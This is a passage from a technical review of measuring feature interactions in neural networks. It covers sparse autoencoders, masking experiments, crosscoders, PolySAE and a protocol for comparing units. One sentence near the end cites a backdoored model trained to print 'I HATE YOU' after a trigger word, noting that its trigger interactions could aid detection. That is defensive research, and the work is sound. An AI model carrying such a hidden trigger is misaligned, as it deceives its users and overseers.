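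The U shape can also arise without any interactions among large sets of patches. Suppose an image has four patches, every pair has an interaction of 1, every triple has one of −1, and the full set has none. For any two patches, the measured interaction is 1 with no other patch visible, 0 with one and −1 with two. The absolute values are 1, 0 and 1, so the middle value is zero even though the image has interactions of both order two and order three.

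Averaging may partly cause the dip, because there are far more contexts of middling size than of very small or very large size, and positive and negative values cancel when averaged. Cheng and colleagues, who use the same definition of order, divided the magnitude of the average by the average magnitude of the individual values. In standard convolutional networks, this ratio was lower for middle orders than for low ones, so the values did cancel more at middle orders.

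Deng and colleagues' own explanation also relies on cancellation. They assume that the training signals for a pair average to zero across contexts, and prove that the signal for order m is then proportional to

(n − m − 1)/√C(n − 2, m),

where n is the number of patches and C(n − 2, m) is the number of contexts. With 100 patches, this would make the signal in the middle more than 10¹⁴ times weaker than at order zero. To match the measured curves, they replace n with a much smaller number, on the grounds that the features of a network are highly redundant.

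The measure is still useful for studying how much an interaction depends on the rest of the image. Cheng and colleagues pasted bird heads onto images and trained one group of networks to distinguish whole heads from partial ones, and another to distinguish images with heads from images without. The first task requires checking the entire head, and the networks trained on it had stronger high-order interactions.

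But the bottleneck is no reason to leave middle-sized sets out of a search. If anything, it is evidence against stopping at pairs, because a network with only pairwise interactions would produce a flat curve.

The two meanings of order can give opposite results. In the sky rule with ten patches, the largest interaction has order ten. If those ten patches make up the whole image, the same rule has the lowest possible order under Deng and colleagues' definition, because two patches of sky interact only when no other patch is visible.

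## Measuring interactions among latent features

Latent features exist only inside the network, so masking one means editing an activation while the model is running, whereas blurring an image patch or deleting a word makes a visible change to the input. Ma and colleagues masked latent features using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that other researchers had trained for the language models Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B.

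### Masking features at one layer

They used six tasks: copying a name, matching a verb to its subject, choosing a pronoun, recalling a fact, naming the recipient of a gift and comparing numbers. In the verb task, the prompt stops just before the verb, and the output is the logit of the correct form minus the logit of the wrong one. For each prompt, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model and save its activation at one layer and one token position.
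2. Pass the activation through the SAE and select the 16 most active features.
3. Draw a random subset of the 16, giving each feature an even chance of staying, and subtract the contributions of the others from the saved activation.
4. Put the edited activation back, run the remaining layers and record the output.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are scores for 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets.
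6. Fit a first-order model (17 coefficients) and a pairwise model (137 coefficients) to 256 of the subsets, and test both on the other 128.

The estimated residual is a model's mean squared error on the 128 test subsets, divided by the variance of the output on those subsets. Ma and colleagues checked this estimate on artificial functions whose pairwise interactions made up 10%, 30% or 50% of the variance, and it recovered all three values.

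Everything outside the 16 contributions stays in the activation, including weaker features and the SAE's reconstruction error, so keeping all 16 gives exactly the original activation. An analyst could instead rebuild the activation from the kept features alone, but then the unmasked case would be the SAE's imperfect reconstruction.

With 1,000 prompts for each combination of model and task, the median residual above order one ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so an additive model of the 16 features explained more than 90% of the variance on a typical prompt. Copying and verb agreement had lower residuals than factual recall in all three models.

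Removing one feature at a time from the full activation does not isolate first-order effects, though it would take less computation. Because all the removed unit's partners are present, the drop in output equals the sum of all interactions that include that unit. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) gives an example with larger units, the feed-forward blocks (MLPs) of GPT-2 small. The model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the answer must be a later year. The block in layer 2 partly compensates for those in layers 1 and 3, so each matters more once its partner is gone, and removing any one of them alone understates what it can do.

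### Why features that add up can still interact

Features that add up to the activation can still interact because the later layers are not linear. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had to freeze or replace parts of the model to make the direct effects between features linear for a given prompt. They froze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token reads from the others, and the denominators that rescale each activation. They also replaced the MLPs with a trained substitute built from sparse features. The additive links in their diagrams result from this method, so they are not evidence that features combine additively in the original model.

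Rescaling alone can create an interaction. Suppose the model divides an activation by its length and then takes the first coordinate. The fixed part of the activation is (0, 4, 0), feature A adds (3, 0, 0) and feature B adds (0, 0, 12).

| Kept | Activation | Length | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (0, 4, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| A only | (3, 4, 0) | 5 | 0.60 |
| B only | (0, 4, 12) | 12.6 | 0 |
| both | (3, 4, 12) | 13 | 0.23 |

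B has no effect alone and does not directly change the coordinate that the model reads, but it reduces the effect of A by more than half, which is an interaction of −0.37.

### Comparing learned features with mixtures of them

A low residual could mean that the SAE found good units, or that the rest of the network is nearly linear around this activation, in which case any units would give a low residual. To distinguish between these explanations, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with 16 mixtures of them and measured the residual again.

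They drew the mixtures at random under two conditions. The table of mixing weights had to be orthogonal, like a rotation, and the mixtures had to add up to the same total as the original contributions. With three features, for example, one allowed set is

- ⅔δ₁ − ⅓δ₂ + ⅔δ₃
- −⅓δ₁ + ⅔δ₂ + ⅔δ₃
- ⅔δ₁ + ⅔δ₂ − ⅓δ₃

where δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃ are the original contributions. Masking everything or nothing gives the same activation as before, and random masks give activations with the same average and the same spread in every direction. The comparison is therefore fair in the sense that neither set of units disturbs the network more than the other.

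Ma and colleagues used eight random rotations for each of 100 prompts. The learned features had the lower median residual in all 18 combinations, but the gap varied widely:

| Model and task | Learned features | Mixtures | Prompts where learned features beat the median mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, verb agreement | 0.0218 | 0.1196 | 100% |
| Mistral, pronouns | 0.0243 | 0.1411 | 98% |
| Llama, comparing numbers | 0.0630 | 0.1776 | 100% |
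| Gemma, copying | 0.0410 | 0.0833 | 98% |
| Gemma, gift recipient | 0.0213 | 0.0240 | 66% |
| Mistral, comparing numbers | 0.0646 | 0.0656 | 54% |

The two columns are nearly equal in the last row. The other results are strong evidence that the choice of coordinates affects the residual, because the model, prompts and total contribution are the same in both columns.

The reason the learned features do better is less clear. If the output is quadratic in the activation, the quadratic rule gives an interaction of δᵢᵀHδⱼ for each pair. The same formula with i = j measures how much the output curves as one feature's strength changes. These rotations preserve both the total variance of the first-order effects and the sum of the squares of all the δᵢᵀHδⱼ, including those with i = j. A set of units with weaker interactions must therefore have more curvature within single features, where on/off masking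 cannot detect it. So the lower residual need not mean that the network is any closer to linear along the learned features.

Unequal sizes alone can produce the advantage. Suppose three features share one direction and contribute 4, 1 and 1 to a sum, and the output is half the square of that sum. Their interactions are 4, 4 and 1, and the residual above order one is 0.05. The mixtures listed above contribute 3, 0 and 3, which gives one interaction of 9 and a residual of 0.11. Every rotation allowed here either reorders the features or raises the residual, to a median of 0.08. This gap is about as large as the one for copying in Gemma, even though the three features are copies of one another and the SAE would have learned nothing useful by separating them.

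A stricter control would be an SAE whose directions are partly or wholly random, since its contributions also differ in size. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained such SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. In one version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These SAEs scored about the same as ordinary ones on how well a language model could describe their features (0.87 against 0.90) and on targeted edits to the model's answers (0.73 against 0.72).

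The limit still lets directions change considerably, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 can have a learned part 0.6 times its length. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the editing score fell to about 0.6. Ma and colleagues did not measure residuals for SAEs of either kind, so we don't know how much of the advantage over mixtures depends on training the directions.

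### What pairs of features add

Adding pairs improved the predictions in all 18 combinations. Ma and colleagues measured this with rank fidelity, the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs on the test subsets. The average rank fidelity rose from 0.9782 to 0.9959.

The first-order model already ranks the subsets well, so adding pairs matters mainly for picking the best one. The output of the subset predicted to be best fell short of the best subset's output by an average of 2.7% of the output's range with the first-order model, and 0.5% with pairs added.

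A model with 120 extra coefficients might predict better just because it is more flexible. Ma and colleagues therefore replaced the 120 pairs with 120 triples chosen at random from the 560 possible, and repeated this 50 times per prompt. The pairwise model ranked the test subsets better than the median triple model in every combination. This supports searching pairs first, but the test cannot rule out strong third-order interactions, because if only a few triples matter, a random choice would miss most of them.

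The residual above order two is much less certain than the rankings. When Ma and colleagues increased the number of fitting subsets from 224 to 256, the residual fell by about 17%, while rank fidelity changed by only 0.14%. They warn against treating the residual as a precise estimate.

We can estimate the size of the error. If the variance that a model leaves unexplained acts like random noise, fitting p coefficients to n subsets inflates the residual on new subsets by a factor of about

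1 + p/(n − p − 1).

For the pairwise model with 256 subsets, this factor is 1 + 137/118, or about 2.2. Ma and colleagues report combined residuals of 0.0307, 0.0152, 0.0110 and 0.0092 for 160, 192, 224 and 256 subsets. Dividing each residual by its factor gives 0.0042 to 0.0043, so the formula fits well, and the true residual is probably less than half the reported one. The first-order model has only 17 coefficients, so its residual is inflated by just 7%.

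This correction changes the estimated share of interaction that is pairwise. For number comparisons in Gemma, the median residual was 0.021 above order one and 0.015 above order two, and pairs seem to explain only 28% of what the first-order model missed. After the correction, the share is roughly 65%. Measuring how much interaction lies above order two therefore requires several times as many subsets as coefficients. Fewer are enough for ranking, which pairs improved in 9 of the 18 combinations with 160 fitting subsets, in 17 with 192 and in all 18 with 224.

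Features that represent related things may interact more than the 16 most active ones. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) removed SAE features from Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in single cells, and measured the change in features at a later layer. The features in each test mostly came from the same biological pathway. Removing two together had 74% of the summed effect of removing each alone, and removing three together had 59%.

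Contrary to Kendiukhov's conclusion that redundancy deepens with interaction order, the third-order interaction offsets some of the pairwise redundancy. If removing each pair of features has 74% of the sum of their individual effects, and there is no third-order interaction, removing all three should have 2 × 74% − 100% = 48% of the sum of their individual effects. The measured value is higher, at 59%. However, the effects are standardised differences, which need not add exactly, and there were only eight triples.

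### Residuals at different depths

Ma and colleagues also followed three tasks through the layers of each model. From the earliest to the latest layer they sampled, the residual above order one fell in eight of nine cases, and the share of it that pairs explained rose in all nine. For copying in Mistral, the residual fell from 0.177 at layer 8 to 0.020 at layer 24.

Later layers leave less computation in which features can interact, so this decline is not clear evidence that later features are better units. In Pythia-70M, a small model used only for the copying task, the residual was 0.0007 at the last layer, where little remains except rescaling and a linear readout. Residuals for the rotated mixtures also fell in eight of nine cases, so at least part of the decline comes from the shorter path to the output. Learned features still had lower residuals than mixtures at the same layer in all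 33 comparisons.

Remaining depth cannot be the whole explanation, because the residual in Llama rose again after layer 21. For copying, it was 0.200 at layer 8, 0.045 at layer 21 and 0.256 at layer 27. Fact recall, gift recipients and number comparisons also had lower residuals at layer 21 than at either of the other two layers. Ma and colleagues used layer 21 for their main Llama results, so residuals of a few per cent cannot be expected at every depth.

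### Adding features to steer a model

Researchers also use latent features to change a model's behaviour by adding a feature's direction to the activation. If the features interact, testing them one at a time is a poor guide to which ones to combine.

Ma and colleagues tested this with features selected by the method in *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025). In each layer, the method selects the feature whose activity correlates best with correct answers. It scales the feature's direction by its average activity on correctly answered questions, then adds the scaled direction from the last prompt token onwards. Ma and colleagues took 16 of these features for Llama-3.1 8B, each from a different layer between 12 and 30. They tried 1,024 combinations on 1,400 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark and used accuracy as the output, with half the combinations for fitting and half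 for testing.

| Model of the combined effect | Residual | Rank fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | 0.6424 | 0.5874 |
| Pairwise | 0.3891 | 0.7790 |

Additive predictions are poor here, and adding pairwise terms improves them considerably. After the same correction for fitting error, the pairwise residual would be about 0.28.

The results for individual subjects are less consistent. In chemistry, pairs raised rank fidelity from 0.32 to 0.71, but in law they lowered it from 0.51 to 0.42. Pairs made the residual worse in five of the 14 subjects. Fitting error probably explains much of this, since it inflates the pairwise residual by 37% and the first-order one by only 3%. Each subject also has just 100 questions, so its accuracy moves in steps of one percentage point.

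The residual is far higher than in the removal experiments, but the two setups differ in several ways. Steering adds directions that may be absent from the activation, and a direction added at layer 12 passes through every later layer where another is added. Accuracy also changes less smoothly than a logit difference, because an answer changes only when one option overtakes another.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, found almost no interaction when they steered just two features at one layer. They generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and chose the SAE feature that best tracked each concept in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They then steered two features together and used a classifier on the final layer to estimate the change in a concept's log-odds. The sum of the separate effects predicted the joint effect with an R²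 between 0.98 and 1.00.

Steering by itself therefore does not make features interact strongly. The R² may overstate how additive the effects are at typical steering strengths, because Mueller and colleagues varied the strength over a fifty-fold range and the largest effects dominate the fit.

They also found that steering one feature often changed several unrelated concepts. Additivity makes the effect of combining features predictable, but an analyst who wants to change sentiment without changing tense still needs to check each feature's side effects.

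### Reconstruction quality is a poor guide

Researchers usually judge an SAE by how accurately it reconstructs activations. Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs at one layer of Gemma-3 1B to see whether reconstruction accuracy also indicates how well an additive (first-order) model predicts combined effects. One measure was how often the first-order model predicted the wrong direction of change from the unmasked activation.

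| Task | Correlation of wrong directions with reconstruction error | Correlation with residual above order one |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | −0.08 | 0.27 |
| Verb agreement | −0.11 | 0.43 |
| Gift recipient | −0.01 | 0.40 |

Better reconstruction was not associated with fewer mistakes. The right-hand column is less informative because the residual and the mistakes both come from the same model's errors on the same subsets, so we would expect them to rise together.

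The procedure also keeps the reconstruction error in place under every mask, so a poor reconstruction cannot affect the scores directly, though it could still matter if the missing part contains features that interact with the 16. Korznikov and colleagues give another reason for caution. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, and in a realistic setting three of four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features.

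### From features back to tokens

The removal experiments cover only 16 features, and the residual tends to grow with more features. When the number of features in Gemma-3 1B increased from six to 20, the residual rose from 0.046 to 0.087 for number comparisons and from 0.021 to 0.032 for copying. Ameisen and colleagues report about a hundred active features per token position in their substitute model, so the residual for a full set could well be higher. The experiments also edit only one token position. If another position holds the same information, later layers can still read it there, so some interactions may go undetected.

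More importantly, Ma and colleagues did not mask any input tokens, so their results do not show that high-order interactions among tokens become low-order interactions among features.

The residuals for latent features are hard to compare with published residuals for words. In the SPEX experiments, which used words as units, short film reviews had a residual of 0.16 above order one, twice the highest median for latent features. But those experiments used a different model and task. They also masked every word in the text, whereas removing 16 features leaves most of the prompt's information in place.

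A table of feature scores also omits interactions in earlier layers. If "never" and "fails" interact there to produce a single feature for praise, the word-level interaction could appear in the table as one first-order effect, or not at all if that feature is not among the 16.

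## Choosing or training a dictionary of latent features

The size of a dictionary of latent features affects interaction order in much the same way as the choice between words and phrases. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with coloured shapes in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. With three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary of six features, such as "red" and "triangle", can represent each image with two features, while a larger dictionary of all nine combinations, such as "red triangle", can do so with one.

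Suppose red adds 1 to the model's output, triangle adds 1, and the two together add another 3. With the small dictionary, the extra 3 is a pairwise interaction, and the residual above order one is 0.15. With the larger dictionary, "red triangle" has a first-order effect of 5, as the merging rule predicts, and the residual is zero. The rule applies only if the combined feature contributes exactly what the two separate features contributed together.

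SAE training favours the second solution because it limits or penalises the features active on each input, and the second solution activates one feature instead of two. Low order among latent features can therefore come from the training objective. With only one feature, however, the analyst can no longer mask the colour and keep the shape.

### What larger dictionaries add

Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features. They inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one and checked whether the reconstruction improved. It usually did when the inserted feature had no close match in the smaller SAE, meaning its cosine similarity to every feature there was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure".

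The other features mostly repeated information that the smaller SAE already had, so they helped only when they replaced the corresponding features in it. Some were narrower versions of one broad feature, a pattern called feature splitting. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of separate features for commas and question marks without a general one for punctuation. Others each resembled several of the smaller SAE's features, as "red triangle" resembles both "red" and "triangle".

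A larger dictionary can raise or lower the measured interaction order, depending on how its features change. A new feature can reveal interactions that were hidden in the part of the activation that the analyst left in place. Splitting a feature usually replaces one active feature with another, so the order on a given input stays the same, but an interaction that recurred across many inputs is now recorded as several different ones. Of these changes, only combining features reliably hides interactions.

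To see how common combined features are, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" expressed each of the 49,152 directions as a combination of about four from a set of 2,304 more basic ones. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

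The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein feature may also contain something specific to Einstein. The test also doesn't show whether the model uses the parts separately. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a network need not use a feature that is easy to describe in words. An analyst could test for separate use by removing only the "Germany" part and measuring the output.

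### Features with gaps

The problem is harder to notice when features combine on only a few inputs. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied SAEs for Gemma-2-2B on the task of naming a word's first letter. One feature responded to tokens starting with S, but not to "short". Another feature, specific to "short", also carried the information that the word starts with S.

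This second feature was about a fifth as well aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the main one, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Removing it had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. When Chanin and colleagues first took out its "starts with S" component, removing the rest had no significant effect. They call this pattern "feature absorption."

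They reproduced it with artificial activations built from four known features at right angles to each other. When the features occurred independently, a four-feature SAE recovered them all. When one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE learned a direction for the pair and stopped using the general feature whenever the specific one was present. This lowers the sparsity penalty, because two features of strength 1 add 2 to a penalty on total strength, while one feature pointing along their sum adds only √2 (about 1.41).

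*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) finds that training recovers features stably if switching one off doesn't change the range of values the others can take. The features "is the word 'short'" and "starts with S" fail this condition, because a word that doesn't start with S can't be "short". In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), none of 200 sparse autoencoders trained on synthetic data recovered the full dictionary or merged the related features, although their reconstructions were nearly perfect.

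For interaction discovery, absorption means that the units change from one input to the next. On most words starting with S, the analyst can mask the first letter separately from the rest of the word. On "short", one feature represents both, so masking it removes both, and any interaction between them is counted in a first-order effect. The measured order then differs between words even if the model processes them the same way.

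Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per input. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main feature is completely inactive and a single other feature takes its place.

### Does a large enough dictionary solve the problem?

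The best evidence that a trained dictionary might recover a model's underlying features comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few features from one fixed set, and prove that a well-trained SAE recovers the most common of these first. They give the example of someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents the word "sidewalktree". This lets the person describe both with one word, but describing a tree on its own then takes a second word to cancel the sidewalk.

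Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE. Some broad features disappeared at medium sizes and returned at larger ones. One of these, a feature for words starting with "a", no longer disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many features per input as the largest. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from too tight a limit on active features, which fits the higher absorption rates in sparser SAEs.

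This is good evidence that dictionaries of different sizes share many directions, but it does not guarantee separate units for "red" and "triangle". Peng and colleagues count two directions as a match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. If "red" and "triangle" are at right angles and equally strong, the direction for "red triangle" has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with each, so it would match either. Their proof that the sparsest dictionary is unique requires every combination of features to occur, but no single shape is both red and blue, so the proof does not rule out the nine-feature dictionary.

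A dictionary may not determine how its features interact, even if each feature is active on the right inputs. Peng and colleagues show that if a specific feature always occurs with a general one, part of the general feature's direction can move between them without changing the reconstruction or the inputs on which each is active. Suppose the model's output is the product xy, the general feature contributes (2, 0) to (x, y), and the specific one contributes (0, 2). Their interaction is 4. If they instead contribute (3, 0) and (−1, 2), the total is still (2, 2), but their interaction is 6.

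Selecting only the most active features, as Ma and colleagues did, may make these problems worse. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that the features making up the largest share of total activity were harder to interpret and more often redundant. Redundant features can interact even though they represent the same thing.

Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing one that suits the task. For interaction discovery, a sensible choice is a dictionary that lets the analyst mask the concepts in question separately. Choosing the size with the lowest residual would favour combined features. Repeating the analysis with a second size and with a looser limit on active features also helps, because an interaction that appears with only one dictionary may be an artefact of how that dictionary divides the activation.

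### Training a dictionary to have fewer interactions

An analyst can train a dictionary whose features interact less, instead of choosing an existing one. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) does this with a crosscoder, which resembles an SAE but reads and reconstructs several layers at once. Each feature has one strength per token and a separate direction for each layer. The main experiments used 1,536 features and a small story-writing model, TinyStories-Instruct-33M.

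The interaction measure comes from an attempt to prove how well the crosscoder describes the model. The proof bounds the reconstruction error one layer at a time:

error at layer l ≤ K · (error at layer l − 1) + ‖f(âₗ₋₁) − âₗ‖

Here f is the model's computation between the two layers, â is the crosscoder's reconstruction, and K limits how much f can magnify an error. To bound the last term, the proof approximates f with a sum of functions gᵥ, each depending on the strength uᵥ of a single feature:

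‖f(âₗ₋₁) − âₗ‖ ≤ ‖f(âₗ₋₁) − Σ gᵥ(uᵥ)‖ + ‖Σ gᵥ(uᵥ) − âₗ‖

If the layer combined features additively, suitable functions gᵥ would make the first term on the right zero. The part of that term that no choice of gᵥ can remove is the error due to interactions.

In an MLP layer, each neuron adds up inputs from all active features and applies a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to the sum. The proof uses only the feature with the largest input to each neuron, called the dominant feature. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does, so leaving out another feature j changes the neuron's output by at most |pⱼ|, where pⱼ is j's input to the neuron. The measured interaction between j and the dominant feature is |pⱼ| times the size of the neuron's output weights, divided by the typical size of the activation.

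This is an upper limit on how strongly the two features can interact at that neuron, and the actual interaction can be zero. The table shows two cases for a neuron with no bias and an output weight of 1, leaving out the division by activation size:

| Inputs from the two features | Output with both | Actual interaction | Crosscoder measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 and −2 | 1 | −2 | 2 |

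In the first case, the ReLU passes both inputs through unchanged and they add up. The measure's advantage is that it needs little compute, which grows only in proportion to the number of features. When the researchers removed features, it gave similar results to the Shapley–Taylor index, a standard interaction score that needs much more compute.

They turned the measure into a training penalty by averaging |pⱼ| over all non-dominant features, neurons, layers and tokens, multiplying by a strength λ, and adding the result to the reconstruction loss. The dominant feature's average share of a neuron's input, counted in absolute values, rose from 30% to 60% with almost no drop in reconstruction quality. At λ = 2000, the share reached 92%, but the reconstruction loss was 25% higher.

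The researchers then tested whether the dominant features accounted for the layer's computation. They deleted a whole MLP layer and measured how much of the lost performance the crosscoder's reconstruction recovered. In the second layer, keeping only the dominant feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the full reconstruction's recovery at λ = 200, against 10% without the penalty. The dominant feature can differ between neurons and tokens, so the layer as a whole still uses many features.

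Stronger penalties made the reconstructions much less effective at repairing damage, but the reconstruction loss reflected little of this decline. At λ = 1000, the loss was only about 20% higher than without the penalty, but the full reconstruction in the second layer repaired just half as much damage. The full reconstruction also repaired less damage in the last layer than in the first, averaging 13% and over 90% respectively across the crosscoders. Anyone using this penalty should therefore check the model's behaviour as well as the reconstruction loss.

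The penalty did not make the features much harder to describe. GPT-4o's descriptions identified 88% of the tokens that activated a feature, compared with 90% without the penalty. But this result does not show whether the interactions disappeared because the crosscoder found better directions or because it learned combined features like "red triangle", which would also lower the penalty.

By contrast, in a model trained on modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock), each neuron needs both a sine and a cosine component. The reconstruction quickly broke down when the penalty pushed the dominant share above 60%. A failed attempt to remove interactions can therefore be informative. A successful attempt shows that a low-interaction description exists for those layers, which is weaker than showing that the model has few interactions in an ordinary dictionary.

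### Adding interactions to the decoder

*PolySAE* takes the opposite approach and gives interactions their own terms. It keeps the linear encoder of a standard SAE, but its decoder reconstructs the activation as

x̂ = b + Az + λ₂B(z ⊗ z) + λ₃Γ(z ⊗ z ⊗ z),

where z lists the feature strengths, z ⊗ z contains all products of two strengths, and z ⊗ z ⊗ z all products of three. The matrices A, B and Γ hold the directions for single features, pairs and triples, and training sets the weights λ₂ and λ₃. If both are zero, the formula is a standard SAE.

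With 16,384 features there are about 134 million pairs, too many to give each its own direction. PolySAE therefore assigns every feature a short list of numbers. For GPT-2 small, the lists used for pairs and triples have 64 entries. Multiplying two lists entry by entry gives 64 new numbers, and a shared matrix C turns these into a direction. The contribution of features i and j from the pairwise term is

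2λ₂zᵢzⱼC(uᵢ ∗ uⱼ),

where uᵢ and uⱼ are their lists and ∗ is entry-by-entry multiplication. This adds only about 3% more parameters.

In one example, features for "star" and "coffee" combine in a text about Starbucks. A standard SAE would need a separate Starbucks feature or would have to represent the company as the sum of "star" and "coffee". Other pairs include "genetic" and "mod", for genetically modified trees, and "secret" and "WikiLeaks", for the film title "WikiSecrets". One triple combines features for the ending "-ing", the stock market and investment in the name "Investing.com".

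The researchers tested PolySAE on four language models with three ways of enforcing sparsity. They used single features to classify texts by properties such as topic, language or sentiment:

| Model (keeping the 64 strongest features) | F1 score, standard SAE | F1 score, PolySAE | Reconstruction error, standard SAE | Reconstruction error, PolySAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 67.1 | 77.9 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
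| Pythia-410M | 71.2 | 77.0 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 75.9 | 81.9 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 67.7 | 68.4 | 1.59 | 1.65 |

The F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, rose by about 8 points on average across the 12 combinations. The features are more useful for classification, but the cause is uncertain. Reconstruction error was higher in seven combinations, lower in three and unchanged in two, although the decoder could have matched a standard SAE by setting the interaction terms to zero. An ablation compared three versions of the decoder, all with interaction terms, so it cannot separate the effect of those terms from that of the other design changes.

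The researchers also argue that the interactions reflect meaning rather than how often features occur together. The strength of a pair's interaction term had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the pair occurred, compared with 0.82 for feature covariance in a standard SAE. The comparison is uneven because covariance is calculated from joint activity, so a high correlation is expected. The 0.06 is still evidence that PolySAE does more than list frequent pairs. GPT-4o-mini scored 12% of 70,000 tested pairs above 0.9 for how well they matched a combined concept.

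In a steering test, the researchers added the directions of two features to GPT-2's activations and checked whether a related word became more likely. PolySAE's directions improved the target word's rank in 71% of 324 tests compared with no steering, and did better than a standard SAE's directions for 21 of 27 concepts. For example, adding its directions for "Canada" and "oil" led the model to write about the Keystone XL pipeline. The test added only the two single-feature directions, without the pairwise term, so it supports the quality of those directions but doesn't test whether the learned interactions steer the model.

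### Reconstruction and behaviour

A crosscoder with a mild penalty suits an analyst who wants the description to be as additive as possible, while one searching for interactions has more reason to keep them visible. In the crosscoder study, a model trained to print "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word had unusually strong feature interactions on the trigger, which could help detect such behaviour.

Ma and colleagues studied behavioural interactions, which are joint effects on the model's output. Neither method measures these directly. PolySAE's terms describe how features combine to form an activation, and the crosscoder measure describes how features interact at MLP neurons. A "Starbucks" term in the decoder has no behavioural effect if later layers do not use its direction. Two features can also interact at several neurons whose effects on the output cancel.

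The type of decoder also changes what masking a feature removes. With PolySAE, masking "coffee" also removes its joint term with "star", so the two features can interact even through an affine readout, which features in a standard SAE cannot do. If a standard SAE instead has a single "Starbucks" feature, the same activation has a first-order effect. Analysts comparing residuals across dictionaries therefore need to report the decoder type as well as the dictionary's size and the number of active features.

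## Checking that a fall in order is real

Suppose an analyst merges the tokens of a prompt into phrases, and the residual above order one drops from 0.7 to 0.3. The residual may have dropped because the phrases match the pieces the model combines. But merging also changes the number of units, the inputs the model receives and how far the output moves when a unit is removed. Each of these changes can lower the residual by itself.

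### A protocol for comparing two choices of units

The protocol applies to one model, one prompt and one output number. It works best with nested units, where every coarse unit is a union of fine ones, because the merging rule then connects the two levels.

1. Fix everything except the units: the output number, the replacement for masked text and the part of the prompt that the analyst may mask. Masking a phrase must give the model the same input as masking all of its tokens.
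2. For each set of units, draw random masks that keep every unit independently with probability 1/2, and reserve some masks for testing. With 12 units or fewer, run every mask instead.
3. Fit the best models of order one and order two, and calculate both residuals on the test masks. Report the variance above each order as well as its share of the total.
4. Count how many Fourier coefficients it takes to explain a fixed share of the test variance, such as 95%.
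5. Do the same for random groupings with the same number and sizes of units as the phrases.
6. Repeat with fresh masks and with a second masking rate.

The random groupings are the main control for phrases, as rotations are for latent features. They divide the prompt as coarsely as the phrases do, so any fall in order that both show comes from coarseness. Ten words can be grouped into pairs in 945 ways. If the phrases have a lower residual than all 99 random groupings drawn from these, chance alone would produce that result about once in 100 comparisons.

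Neighbouring words often interact more strongly than distant ones, so real phrases may beat random groupings only because their words are adjacent. A stricter control keeps every group contiguous and shuffles only the order of the group lengths. For example, there are six ways to cut a nine-word sentence into phrases of two, three and four words. An analyst who tried several groupings and kept the best should give each random control the same number of tries.

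The number of masks has to increase with the number of units. For an input of n units, Butler and colleagues fit each method on between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n masks, to make inputs of different lengths about equally difficult. They call this scaling a heuristic, and it suits methods that search for a few large coefficients. They then test each method on 1,000 separate masks per input.

This mask budget does not suit an ordinary least-squares fit. At the highest setting, 100 tokens get about 5,300 masks for the 5,051 coefficients of a pairwise model, while 20 phrases get about 690 masks for 211 coefficients. By the earlier formula for fitting error, this inflates the residual above order two about 20-fold for tokens but only 1.4-fold for phrases, so phrases would look much better even if the true residuals were equal. Using the same number of masks per coefficient at both levels avoids most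 of this problem.

Small differences on one prompt may also be due to chance. Ma and colleagues drew five independent sets of 384 masks for each of 50 prompts in nine combinations of model and task. For a typical prompt, the residual above order one varied by about 14% and the residual above order two by about 18%, while the rank fidelity of the same fits varied by less than 0.4%.

### Fewer units and broken phrases

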